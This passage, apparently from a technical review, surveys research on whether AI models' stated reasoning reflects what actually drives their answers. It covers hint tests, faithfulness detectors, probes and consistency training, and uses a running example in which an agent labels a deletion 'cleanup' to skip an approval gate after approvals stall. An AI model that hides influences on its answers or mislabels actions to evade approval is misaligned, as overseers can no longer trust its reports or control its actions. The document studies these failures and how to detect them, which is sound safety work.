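Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, turn these ideas into measurements. Let P be the prompt, which for the agent includes its instructions and the log. Let C be the reasoning and A the answer, here the label. In faithful reasoning, the information that determines the answer flows from P through C to A. In unfaithful reasoning, some of it takes a shortcut from P directly to A. Faithful reasoning has to have three properties:

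- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low, where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Someone who knows only the reasoning can predict the label.
- Completeness: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, where I is mutual information. For someone who already knows the reasoning, the prompt gives no further help in predicting the label.
- Necessity: changing C changes A.

The sentence about the test folder is sufficient for the label "cleanup", because anyone who reads it would predict that label, but it isn't necessary if the model would have written "cleanup" without it.

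To measure completeness and necessity, Jia and her coauthors record the probability that the model gives to each possible answer. They then block its access to the prompt or to the reasoning while it answers, and record the probabilities again. The Kullback–Leibler divergence expresses how far apart two such sets of probabilities are:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) ln[p(a) / q(a)],

where the sum runs over the possible answers a. The two measures are:

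- completeness gap = D(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C)), which should be small;
- necessity = D(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P)), which should be large.

Some invented numbers show how these work for the folder. Suppose that with both the log and the reason, the model gives "cleanup" a probability of 0.95 and "change-state" 0.05. With the log alone, "cleanup" gets 0.94. Necessity is then

0.95 ln(0.95/0.94) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.06) ≈ 0.001,

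so the reason made almost no difference. That is the right verdict if the stalled calls drove the choice. However, the same numbers could come from a sound case in which the log plainly shows the agent creating the folder, because the model could work out the label again without the sentence. If the log left the creator unclear, and "cleanup" fell to 0.50 without the reason, necessity would be about 0.49.

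The completeness gap has a different weakness. It stays small when an unmentioned influence favors the label that the reason already supports. For example, if "cleanup" gets 0.90 from the reason alone, the gap is only about 0.017, even though the reason omits the stalled calls. To expose such an influence, an engineer needs a case in which the influence and the reason favor different labels.

Another measure uses gradients, which show how sensitive the answer is to a small change in the model's internal representation of each word. If g(t) is that sensitivity for word t, the reasoning's share is the sum of g(t) over the words in the reasoning, C, divided by the sum over all words. A higher share indicates that the answer depends more on the reasoning, while a higher share for the prompt indicates that the model took a shortcut from the prompt to the answer.

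Jia and colleagues tested the measures on cases where two models had changed their answers to science questions after seeing a hint. Four frontier models judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. The entropy and gradient measures also ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, but the divergence measure of necessity ranked the two models in the wrong order. In a separate test, the completeness gap varied erratically with the model's certainty in its answer, which is a problem for labels assigned with near certainty. The gradient measures did better, but each measure had only one pair of models to rank, and the ranking used averages over many cases.

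### How often models leave out a hint

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the hint test on 12 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and again with each of six hints, all of which pointed to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the written reasoning depended on the hint. A second method searched the reasoning for telltale phrases, such as "the professor believes", and sent a case to a panel of three other models only if it found none.

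| Hint | Influenced cases | Acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question contain this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
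| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The sixth hint only reordered the options, so there was no added text to acknowledge.

The two methods differ most on the hint that cites a professor. A phrase search counts any mention of the professor, even if the model then claims to have reached the answer independently. The stricter test is whether the reasoning gives the hint as a reason for the answer. An operator who searches an agent's reasons for the word "approval" would have the same problem.

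The rate at which models acknowledged hints, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4, ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference. The wording of the test probably matters a good deal. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, while an earlier study by Chen and colleagues reported 39%. Young's hints were more explicit, and the model version and the criteria for acknowledgment may also have differed.

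The first row of the table is the most worrying for an agent, because models acknowledged the influence of their own previous answer least often. An agent's session log contains the labels it gave earlier, so a model that labels each deletion "cleanup" because it labelled the last one that way is under much the same influence as a model that is told its previous answer.

### From a rate to a single case

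A gate has to decide about one call, and the harness can't determine from an average acknowledgment rate of 70% whether the reason given for that call is among the other 30%.

When a model switches to a hinted answer, the switch alone cannot show that the hint produced the answer in that case. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) took problems that a model had got wrong and asked them again with a hint toward the right answer. They kept the runs in which the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. When they asked these problems once more without the hint, the model solved 59% of them, so in many of these cases it could have reached the hinted answer by itself.

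*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the first benchmark for single cases. It defines a detector as a function f(q, C) that takes a question q and the reasoning C, and returns 1 if the reasoning is unfaithful and 0 if it is faithful. A detector that receives only the journal entry must give the same verdict on the sound deletion and the one driven by stalled calls, because its input is the same in both cases. A detector that also receives the log could pick up the stalled calls, but they are only grounds for suspecting that the reasoning is unfaithful.

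Nobody can observe the model's internal reasoning, so Shen and colleagues had to define the correct verdicts by visible signs. One group of signs suggests post-hoc reasoning, in which the model justifies an answer it has already chosen. The other suggests a spurious chain, whose steps have no real connection to the question or the answer. The most common sign was a skipped step, at 24.36%, followed by a selective explanation, at 19.74%.

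Two experts labelled over 1,000 pieces of reasoning by four models, on questions in logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions. They worked separately, then discussed the cases where they disagreed or felt unsure, discarded those they could not resolve, and finally checked each other's labels. Their final agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 to 0.97 depending on the domain. Agreement after discussion, with the unresolved cases removed, shows that the experts applied the signs consistently, but it can't show that the signs reveal what happened inside the model.

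Shen and colleagues tested eleven methods, including random guessing and a measure of text fluency, against these labels. The table gives six methods' F1 scores for flagging unfaithful reasoning, out of 100 and averaged here over the four domains.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 40 | 40 | 26 | 23 |
| Remove steps and see whether the answer changes | 40 | 34 | 31 | 40 |
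| Add mistakes and see whether the answer changes | 57 | 47 | 35 | 40 |
| Trace the answer's probability through the steps | 51 | 43 | – | – |
| Judge model, step by step | 67 | 62 | 51 | 39 |
| Judge model, whole reasoning | 74 | 71 | 57 | 47 |

A judge that read the whole reasoning did best on average for every model. It did better than the judge that looked for errors in each step, which fits the distinction between a mistaken reason and an unfaithful one. The test of adding mistakes to the reasoning worked best in mathematics, where each step tends to depend on the one before. When steps depended less on each other, the altered step often didn't matter, so the answer stayed the same whether or not the reasoning was faithful.

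The judge's F1 scores were lower for the two stronger models, which Shen and colleagues attribute to more misleadingly plausible explanations. Part of the drop occurred because unfaithful cases were rarer, which lowers F1, and the scores for random guessing fell too. But the judge's lead over guessing also shrank, from 34 points on Llama to 24 on Gemini, so Shen and colleagues may be partly right.

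### Where the answer is wrong

Angdembay and colleagues reanalyzed the same benchmark to check whether its detectors had found unfaithful reasoning or only wrong answers. They used AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen unfaithful case than to a randomly chosen faithful one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

Of the 340 cases in the released data that the experts marked unfaithful, 233 (69%) had a wrong answer. Someone who knew only whether each answer was wrong could therefore score about 0.70 without reading the reasoning. None of the automatic metrics did better, including step removal, checks on whether each step follows from the earlier ones, and maps of how the steps depend on one another. Only a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, scored higher, at 0.782.

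Angdembay and colleagues then separated right answers from wrong ones, so that spotting errors could no longer raise a detector's score. On right answers, the best metrics scored 0.63 to 0.67 and the judge scored 0.830. On wrong answers, no metric scored detectably above chance, and the judge fell to 0.679, which means it would rank a faithful error and an unfaithful one in the wrong order about a third of the time.

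The step-removal metric was worse than useless, because it pointed the wrong way. It removes each step in turn and averages the change in the probability of the final answer:

S = (1/T) Σ |P(a | C) − P(a | C without step i)|,

where T is the number of steps and a is the answer. A high S supposedly means that the answer depends on the stated steps. Used that way, the metric had an AUROC of 0.349, so it usually rated unfaithful reasoning as the more faithful. On right answers, the average S was 0.230 for reasoning that the experts considered faithful and 0.405 for post-hoc reasoning.

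Angdembay and colleagues' explanation is the same ambiguity that appears in the folder example. A model that has solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, so removing the step changes little, whereas a justification built around a given answer may fail without one of its parts. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that a reason was unfaithful because the label stayed the same after a harness deleted "I created this folder" from it.

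The share of unfaithful reasoning that comes with wrong answers is less certain. The benchmark's own paper reports 204 unfaithful cases with wrong answers and 185 with right ones, which would make the share 52% and lower the score from knowing whether the answer is correct to about 0.64. The experts may also have seen that an answer was wrong and judged its reasoning more harshly as a result. Angdembay and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but they found the same reversal of the step-removal metric in their own hinted runs, which used no annotators and included only right answers. Those runs are somewhat biased toward showing the reversal, though, because the genuine examples came from problems the model could already solve.

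In a gate, wrong labels do the harm, and the evidence that unfaithful reasoning can be detected is weakest for those labels. The judge scored better on right answers, but that gives little reassurance in the stalled-approval case, because the experts marked reasoning as unfaithful when it showed a sign such as a skipped step, and the sentence about the test folder shows no such sign.

### Answers that come before the reasoning

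A model's internal state might show what led to a label when its written reasoning doesn't. As the model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a fact, such as the model's final answer, from these numbers.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* describes probes that predict an answer before the model has written any reasoning. The experiment used five small models and four kinds of yes-or-no question. For each layer, the researchers averaged the activations at the last word of the prompt over questions that the model went on to answer "yes", and subtracted the average for "no":

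w = μ(yes) − μ(no).

To predict a model's answer to a new question, the researchers measured how closely the model's activations pointed in the direction of w. For questions about anachronisms and about acceptable behavior, the AUROC was at least 0.988 for every model. It ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 for sports and from 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction. Reasoning helped the models more on these last two tasks, so they presumably worked out more of the answer while writing the reasoning.

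The researchers then tested whether this direction influences the answer. While the model wrote its reasoning, they added a multiple of w to its activations at each step. This often flipped a correct answer, and did so more often than adding a vector of the same length in an unrelated direction. In one example, a model that had answered correctly claimed after the change that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and used this to support the opposite answer. In other cases, the model stated true premises but drew a conclusion that did not follow from them.

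A grounding check could catch the false claim about Messi, and a support check could catch the conclusion that doesn't follow. Neither would detect reasoning that the model had written to justify a correct answer.

A model can settle on an answer early and still be influenced by its reasoning. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they replaced it with misleading reasoning, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms. The models did not need their own reasoning to answer those questions, but different reasoning could still change their answers. In the sound version of the folder case, a probe might well predict "cleanup" before the model starts writing its reason, because the log already shows who made the folder.

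The steering result is also not conclusive, because the researchers changed the activations during the final answer as well as during the reasoning, and so may partly have pushed the model toward a particular answer word. They tried only one model with special training in reasoning, the kind that agents often run on. The probes had some success in predicting that model's answers, but steering rarely changed them.

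### Detecting unfaithful reasoning from activations

Detecting unfaithful reasoning is a separate task from predicting the label. Angdembay and colleagues trained probes to detect it, using the experts' labels. On wrong answers, where the metrics had failed, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B distinguished faithful from unfaithful reasoning with an AUROC of 0.67. On right answers, only the probe on Qwen2.5 7B gave a statistically reliable result, with an AUROC of 0.70. Probes trained on right answers did not work on wrong ones, and vice versa, so an operator would probably need more than one.

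The Llama probe seems to add information to a judge's scores. Its scores on wrong answers were nearly uncorrelated with the judge's, and combining the two did modestly better than the judge alone. This result comes from one model and 144 cases.

Training data is also scarce, because experts have labelled so few examples. A designer can create more by telling a model to justify a given answer, but a detector that does very well on these examples can still miss unfaithful reasoning that the model wasn't told to produce. In the folder setting, the designer would order the agent to defend "cleanup" and use the results as examples of unfaithful reasoning. Angdembay and colleagues tried this approach with mathematics problems on seven models. Probes could recognize the ordered justifications in all seven, but in the two models with expert labels, such probes didn't recognize the reasoning that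 the experts had marked unfaithful. Probes trained on unmentioned hints transferred better, though only to wrong answers, and the transfer depended on the model and the kind of problem.

A more elaborate detector, VERITAS, follows the activations through the whole of the reasoning. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, describe how it works:

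1. A model reads the question and the finished reasoning, and the program records its activations at the ends of sentences and clauses, layer by layer.
2. A mathematical translation turns each activation into the words that it disposes the model to produce later.
3. By comparing faithful and unfaithful reasoning about the same question, the program finds words that are more closely associated with the faithful kind.
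4. For new reasoning, it measures how closely the activations match those words, and how the match changes from layer to layer and from the beginning of the reasoning to the end.
5. A simple classifier turns these measurements into a verdict.

Across the four domains of FaithCoT-Bench, balanced accuracy averaged 0.72 with one reading model and 0.70 with another, compared with 0.5 for guessing. On the biology questions, it was only 0.64 and 0.62.

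Wang and colleagues report that VERITAS has a large advantage over judge models, but their judges were small models that scored little above chance. In the reanalysis by Angdembay and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's AUROC of 0.782 is at least as good as VERITAS's averages of 0.77 and 0.71. The two studies used different test procedures, so this doesn't settle which is better, but it makes it doubtful that VERITAS beats a competent judge. Some of VERITAS's accuracy may also come from recognizing wrong answers, as with the simpler metrics.

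VERITAS usually examines the activations of a model that did not write the reasoning. If Gemini wrote the text, for example, the activations show how Llama or Qwen represents it, not how Gemini reached its answer. They may contain useful signs of poor reasoning, but they cannot show directly that the reasoning failed to produce the answer.

### Information that a model may not use

Even with activations from the right model, a probe can find information that the model doesn't use, because the probe is a separate classifier. Suppose the model's score for "cleanup" is u · h, where h is the activation and u holds the weights that the model applies to it. A probe with weights w predicts who made the folder from w · h. If u · w = 0, adding a multiple of w to h can change the probe's prediction without changing the score for "cleanup". Real models are more complicated, but the same thing can happen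 in them.

In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) studied small models that wrote a rationale and then a claim that a program could check. They trained the models so that a simple classifier could predict the program's verdict from the activations over the rationale. For explanations of computer code, the classifier reached 98.6% accuracy and the claims were correct. The rationales were fluent but described unrelated algorithms, so they did not express the correct information that the activations contained.

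The reverse also occurred in an artificial task. A model without this training always produced the right claim, but the classifier could recover that claim from the activations over the rationale in under 5% of cases, so the model evidently got the answer from somewhere else.

Activation patching is a better test of whether the information has an effect. In the folder example, an engineer would run the model once on a folder the agent made and once on a colleague's, then copy the activations at the reason's tokens from the second run into the first and see whether the label changes to match. When Ananthula and Kumarappan did this in their artificial task, the claim changed to match the copied activations in 73% to 89% of cases for the specially trained models and 31% for the ordinary one. Copying at the last layer had no effect because there was no later layer to carry the change to the claim.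 Patching can show that the activations at a reason's tokens influence the label, but the reason's words may still misdescribe that influence.

### What an operator has access to

Which of these tests an operator can run depends on what the model's provider reveals.

| Test | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Change the circumstances and rerun the step | The ability to call the model again |
| Replace the reason and resample the label | A way to insert text into the model's own output |
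| Compare the probabilities of labels | Those probabilities, or enough reruns to estimate them |
| Use gradients, probes or activation patching | The model's weights |
| Replay the reasoning in an open model | The full text of the reasoning |

Many agents run on closed models, whose weights only the provider has. Angdembay and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot probe such models at all. Some simpler methods need the probabilities of individual words as well as the text, and FaithCoT-Bench has no scores for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini on the three methods that use these probabilities.

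Providers may also withhold the reasoning or replace it with a summary. Editing the summary can't show whether the reasoning produced the label, because the model generated the label after the hidden reasoning, without the summary in its context. Even an accurate summary may omit the one clause that mentions the stalled calls.

Young's results suggest that models often acknowledge a hint in their reasoning but leave it out of the final answer. A keyword search found some acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young calls this suppression, which may be too strong, since the prompt asked the models to select an answer and a short reply has little room to explain how the model chose it. But an agent's reason field is also short, so a harness that keeps only that field may lose an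 acknowledgment that the full reasoning contained.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor. Some models used as judges do not write out their reasoning. The guard models RealGuard and LR-Guard, for example, reason in their internal states and reconstruct that reasoning as text on demand. If a guard produces the text after its verdict, editing the text can't show what led to the verdict. An operator without access to the guard's weights would have to change the case being classified and see whether the verdict and the explanation change together.

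## Training models so that reasoning and label agree

Developers can try to train a model so that its reasoning supports its labels, which would leave the harness fewer contradictions to catch at run time. An operator who can only call the finished model has to test its labels from outside.

In *ConsisGuard*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) apply this training to guardrails that write out their reasoning before labelling a text harmful or harmless. They call it under-enforcement when a guardrail describes a harm in its reasoning but answers "harmless", and over-enforcement when it finds nothing wrong but answers "harmful". In the folder setting, the equivalent of under-enforcement would be an agent writing "The user asked me to remove the old export module" and then declaring "cleanup", which would skip the approval that its stated reason calls for.

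### How ConsisGuard works

Let C be a written safety policy, X the text to classify, R the guardrail's reasoning and Y its label. Wang and colleagues want R to apply the policy correctly to the text ("policy grounding") and Y to follow from R ("decision entailment"). A judge model scores both, with 10 as the top mark, and a weight λ combines them:

S = λ S(grounding) + (1 − λ) S(entailment).

The first stage of training has four steps:

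1. Wang and colleagues take texts with known labels from the training data for GuardReasoner, an earlier reasoning guardrail.
2. They give a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, the policy, the text and the correct label, and it writes reasoning that leads to that label.
3. The judge scores the result, and they discard examples below a threshold.
4. They train a smaller model to reproduce the reasoning and then the label, by minimizing −log p(R, Y | C, X).

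The second stage works on the model's activations. Wang and colleagues look for the attention heads (components that carry information between positions in the text) that matter most for writing the reasoning, and for those that matter most for choosing the label. They add up the average activations of each group to get two vectors, v(R) and v(Y). Examples with high scores supply reference values, v\*(R) and v\*(Y), and training adds a penalty for departing from them:

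‖v(R) − v\*(R)‖² + ‖v(Y) − v\*(Y)‖² + η ‖(v(Y) − v(R)) − (v\*(Y) − v\*(R))‖².

The term weighted by η is meant to preserve the link between reasoning and deciding, but it is zero whenever the other two terms are zero. It therefore adds no new target and only increases the penalty when the two vectors drift in different directions. The formula does not measure whether different reasoning would have led to a different label.

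The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter version, averaged over five prompt benchmarks and five response benchmarks. DPO (direct preference optimization), an alternative to the second stage, trains a model to prefer the better of two outputs.

| Model | F1, prompts | F1, responses | S, prompts | S, responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 69.94 | 68.05 | 8.39 | 8.50 |
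| GuardReasoner-8B | 80.82 | 81.22 | – | – |
| DPO | 80.69 | 80.88 | 9.65 | 9.71 |
| ConsisGuard | 81.58 | 81.65 | 9.36 | 9.42 |

ConsisGuard leads GuardReasoner by less than one point, and the results don't include the spread across training runs. The second stage adds a similarly small gain, since the first stage alone reached 81.10 on prompts and 80.78 on responses. DPO produced the highest consistency scores (S) but not the most accurate labels, so a higher S does not by itself mean a better classifier.

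An average score is also hard to turn into a contradiction rate. The judge's instructions reserve scores of 1 to 3 for reasoning and labels that plainly conflict, but the judge also deducts points for incomplete reasoning. An average of 9.4 could mean that most outputs had small gaps, or that 92.5% scored 10 and 7.5% contradicted themselves and scored 2. Wang and colleagues also used the same kind of score to select the training examples, so the model had learned from text that the judge rated highly. They acknowledge that the judge may be biased and that more human validation is needed. They tested only text moderation, not agents.

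### When only the answer earns a reward

Many reasoning models learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A common method, GRPO, samples several outputs for the same case and compares each output's reward r with the group's mean μ and standard deviation σ:

A = (r − μ) / σ.

If A is positive, training raises the probability of everything in the output, including the reasoning. If it is negative, training lowers it.

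Suppose "cleanup" is the right label for the folder, and a right label scores 1 point. The model samples four outputs, pairing each of two reasons with each of two labels, "cleanup" and "change-state". The reasons are "I created this folder for a test", which is true, and "The user asked me to remove the old export module", which is false. Both outputs with "cleanup" get A = 1, and both with "change-state" get A = −1. The output that gives the false reason and then "cleanup" therefore gets the same A as the one that gives the true reason and then "cleanup", even though the false reason contradicts that label.

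Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, tracked the effects of such a reward during training. They used questions about counting and spatial relations to train a model that takes both images and text. Accuracy rose, while agreement between the reasoning and the answer generally declined. They call this agreement "faithfulness", but make clear that they did not test whether the reasoning produced the answer. Results also varied widely between runs that differed only in random seed. The closed models they tested, including o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were much more consistent than the open ones, so the decline is not inevitable in capable models.

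The obvious remedy is to reward the model only when its answer is right and its reasoning agrees with it. Zhao and colleagues found that this helped preserve agreement. In another run, they tried to teach the model to resist misleading text by adding a hint to some questions. The hint was a caption or an opening line of reasoning, and it was sometimes correct and sometimes wrong. With the stricter reward, the model learned to follow the correct hints, which easily earned full credit, but did not learn to tell them from the wrong ones.

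Agreement between reasoning and label is also not always desirable. When Zhao and colleagues started models' reasoning with a false statement, some models repeated the falsehood and still chose the right answer. The models that best resisted the false start were also the most inconsistent. Training for agreement could lead such a model to correct its reasoning or to follow the bad reasoning to a wrong answer. The same two outcomes are possible whenever an agent writes its reason before its label and the reason contains a mistake.

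### Learning to argue for a known label

Training a model on written rationales teaches it more directly to make its reasoning and label agree. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, asked models whether an image would persuade people of a message such as "Make coffee at home". Models without this training tended to answer "persuasive" whenever the image contained something relevant, such as a coffee machine. The researchers trained four smaller models on rationales that larger models had written for the correct labels. Only some of these rationales covered evidence on both sides.

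Averaged over the four, the label followed from the rationale about 9 percentage points more often than in untrained models that reasoned first, and about 7 points more often than after reinforcement learning that rewarded only the answer. GPT-5 judged whether each label followed, and its verdicts matched human ones almost perfectly on a validation sample. Lee and colleagues attribute the gain to how they made the training rationales. The larger models had the correct label when they wrote the rationales, so 98% to 100% of a sample led to that label.

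The main objection to this kind of training rests on the same fact. A model given a label to justify can usually do so, whether or not the label is right. A smaller model trained on these justifications may learn to write a convincing case for whatever label it is inclined to choose. Its reasons and labels will then agree more often, but their agreement will be weaker evidence that the label is right.

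Some invented numbers for 1,000 tool calls show what is at stake. Training can raise the pass rate of a support check from 91.6% to 98.8% in two quite different ways:

| | Right, passes | Right, fails | Wrong, passes | Wrong, fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 776 | 24 | 140 | 60 |
| After: better arguments for the same labels | 792 | 8 | 196 | 4 |
| After: most contradictions resolved correctly | 852 | 8 | 136 | 4 |

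Before training, a pass multiplies the odds that a label is right by 0.97/0.70 ≈ 1.39. Afterwards, the multiplier is about 1.01 if training has improved only the model's arguments and 1.02 if it has corrected the labels, much like the figure for READER's rationales. The check becomes nearly useless in both cases, because the errors it used to catch either now pass or, if the labels have been corrected, are gone. An operator can't tell which has happened from the rate of agreement or the value of a pass, but can from the number of wrong labels that pass, which rises from 140 to 196 if only the arguments have improved and falls slightly to 136 if the labels have been corrected.

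Neither study's main results include that number, but both offer clues. Wang and colleagues found that outputs with lower consistency scores also had lower F1, so the score was informative about errors in their data. They do not show whether it was as informative after training. In Lee and colleagues' study, models that learned from rationales reached a balanced accuracy of 72.5% to 75.7%, compared with 72.1% to 74.6% for models trained on the labels alone. The rationales therefore made little difference to how often the labels were right, and about a quarter were still wrong.

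Lee and colleagues also tested whether the evidence in a rationale affected the label. GPT-5 wrote an instruction to weaken the evidence cited in the rationale, an image editor carried it out, and the researchers checked whether the model became less confident in its original answer. On average, the untrained models responded to these edits most often. One of the four trained models became notably less responsive, while the others changed less. This partly supports the objection, because models that justify a label without relying on the justification would show the same pattern. Lee and colleagues offer a milder explanation, that the training rationales listed many visual details, so the models learned to cite minor ones along with those that mattered. Human reviewers also judged only about 75% of the edits successful.

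Two other findings count against the objection. The rationales described the images more accurately, with 79.3% judged grounded, compared with 61.5% for the untrained models and 67.6% after answer-only reinforcement learning. A model that had learned only to sound convincing would not be expected to improve in groundedness, although the judge for groundedness agreed only moderately with people. Rationales written with the label were also very similar in meaning to those written without it (91.6% on an automatic measure). This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two descriptions of the same coffee machine can be similar and still support opposite verdicts.

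### Rewarding evidence

A better reward would depend on something that a persuasive writer cannot supply. Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, reward individual steps of reasoning according to the evidence behind them. Their training questions require facts from several documents, and the data identifies which documents are needed. A verifier checks whether each step relies only on those documents. The program then multiplies the usual training signal for that step by M:

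| | Supported step | Unsupported step |
|---|---|---|
| Output better than average (A > 0) | M = 1 | M = α |
| Output no better than average (A ≤ 0) | M = α | M = 1 |

The best results came with α = 0, where unsupported steps are not rewarded when the answer is right and supported steps are not penalized when it is wrong.

The required evidence for the folder would be the log entry showing who created it. The statement "I created this folder to unpack a download" supports the label "cleanup", so it would get full marks for agreement even if the agent had made the folder for a test. FaithRL's rule would give it no credit because the log does not support it. "This folder is large" would also get no credit, even if true, because the label does not require evidence about size.

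During training with FaithRL, the share of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5%, while GRPO and another method that rewards only outcomes brought no meaningful improvement. Averaged over two models and three benchmarks, FaithRL's rate of wrong answers was 4.7 percentage points lower than that of those two methods, and its rate of correct answers was 1.6 points higher. The rise in supported steps is partly to be expected, because the training directly rewards them. On mathematics problems unlike the training questions, the improvement was 6.5 points.

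The step rule does not deserve all the credit for the better answers. FaithRL also changes the reward for the final answer so that declining to answer costs less than being wrong. If a model starts with a share x of correct answers and a share y of wrong ones, a correct answer earns y, an unnecessary refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer costs x. A model therefore gains by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds x/(x + y). With starting rates of 59.2% and 16.3%, the threshold is about 78%. For one of the two models, Gui and colleagues tested the parts separately:

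| Training | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 82.8% | 14.4% |
| With the new answer reward only | 79.8% | 8.8% |
| With the step rule only | 77.8% | 12.0% |
| With both | 82.4% | 7.3% |

The step rule alone made the model less accurate than ordinary GRPO, but it helped when the model also had a good reason to decline.

The method needs training cases in which someone has marked the necessary evidence. An agent designer could produce these fairly easily, since whoever builds a practice environment knows who made each folder. The extra checking increased the computing time for training by 13.7%. But even a reasoning step that the evidence supports may have had no effect on the answer. For example, a model could cite the right log entry but choose "cleanup" because approvals had stalled.

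### Changing the fact that the reason cites

To reach that problem, a reward has to compare the model's behavior in more than one case. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train models on the relations between their answers to related inputs, as well as on each answer separately. They propose to maximize

L(θ) + λ E[φ],

where L is an ordinary training objective for a model with parameters θ, and φ is 0 if a set of answers is consistent and −1 if it is not. The expectation E averages over sampled answers, and λ sets how much consistency counts.

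One of their examples bases a reward on changing the case and rerunning the model. The trainer changes the factor that the reasoning presents as decisive, and the model gets φ = 0 only if its reasoning explains how the two answers compare. For example, if an agent labels a deletion "cleanup" because it created the folder, the trainer would alter the log to show that a colleague created it. If the agent wrote "I created this folder" and "cleanup" in both versions, its reasoning and label would agree each time, but it would fail the test.

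The test changes only facts that the reason mentions. An agent that chooses "cleanup" only for its own folders, and only when approvals have stalled, would still pass if its reason mentioned neither condition. The training cases therefore also need to vary facts that the reasons leave out.

Pres and colleagues also warn that a model can satisfy a consistency rule by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself, so they keep the ordinary objective alongside the rule. Another risk is that merely plausible explanations may persuade the people who judge consistency. The paper also cites experiments in which consistency training made models more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. As a position paper, it offers a way to define the reward but no evidence that the reward works for labels on tool calls.

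An experiment could settle whether these rewards avoid the objection. A researcher would train three copies of one model on the same cases, the first on labels alone, the second on rationales written for known labels, and the third with rewards tied to evidence and to changed facts. Each copy would then label new cases, and a judge that played no part in training would check the reasons given. The objection would be right about rationale training if the judge passed more wrong labels from the second copy than from the first, and the second copy's labels responded no better when the decisive fact changed. The rewards would avoid the objection if the judge passed fewer wrong labels from the third copy and that copy's labels changed when they should, including in response to facts that training had not varied.

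An easier experiment would test the training data. The researcher would give the larger model deliberately wrong labels, ask it for rationales, and run the rationales through a filter like ConsisGuard's. If the filter accepted nearly as many rationales for wrong labels as for right ones, it would be selecting good arguments whether or not their conclusions were true.

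## What it costs to check every label

A check on labels is practical in a working agent if it gives its verdict before the action runs, takes a tolerable amount of time and money, raises few false alarms, and catches enough wrong labels to make a difference. It has to meet all four requirements together, because a check that never flags anything would meet the first three without catching any wrong labels.

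### A session of 200 actions

Suppose an agent labels 200 actions in one session and gets two wrong. A check that catches 80% of wrong labels and flags 5% of correct ones will raise, on average, 1.6 true alarms (2 × 0.80) and 9.9 false ones (198 × 0.05), so only about 14% of its alarms are right. With a false-positive rate of 0.4%, the rate Anthropic measured for auto mode, it would raise only 0.8 false alarms on average, and about 67% of its alarms would be right.

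More generally, let p be the share of labels that are wrong, s the share of those that the check catches, and f its false-positive rate. The share of alarms that are right is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

If 1% of labels are wrong and the check catches 80% of them, at least half of its alarms are right only if it flags fewer than about 0.81% of correct labels. Catching more wrong labels helps little. If a check that flags 5% of correct labels caught every wrong one, the share of alarms that are right would rise only from 14% to 17%. The share also depends heavily on how rare wrong labels are. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, a check that catches 80% of wrong labels and flags only 0.4% of correct ones is right in only about 17% of its alarms.

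An 80% catch rate may be optimistic at such low false-positive rates. Na's LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful items with its threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate. A check with those rates would average 0.9 true alarms and 2.0 false alarms in this session.

These averages hold however the errors cluster, but calculating the chance of at least one false alarm requires assuming that the check errs independently on each action. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, that chance is 1 − 0.996¹⁹⁸ ≈ 55%, and at 5% a false alarm is practically certain. Real sessions break this assumption because an agent runs the same test script many times, and a check that misreads the script once will probably misread it again. If the 198 sound actions came in 22 groups of nine near-identical ones, and the check gave each group a single verdict, the chance of any false alarm at 0.4% would fall to about 8%, but each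 wrong verdict would flag all nine actions in its group.

Wrong labels can also share a cause. A check that misses each of the two faults 20% of the time misses both in 4% of sessions if it judges them independently, but in 20% if it always gives them the same verdict.

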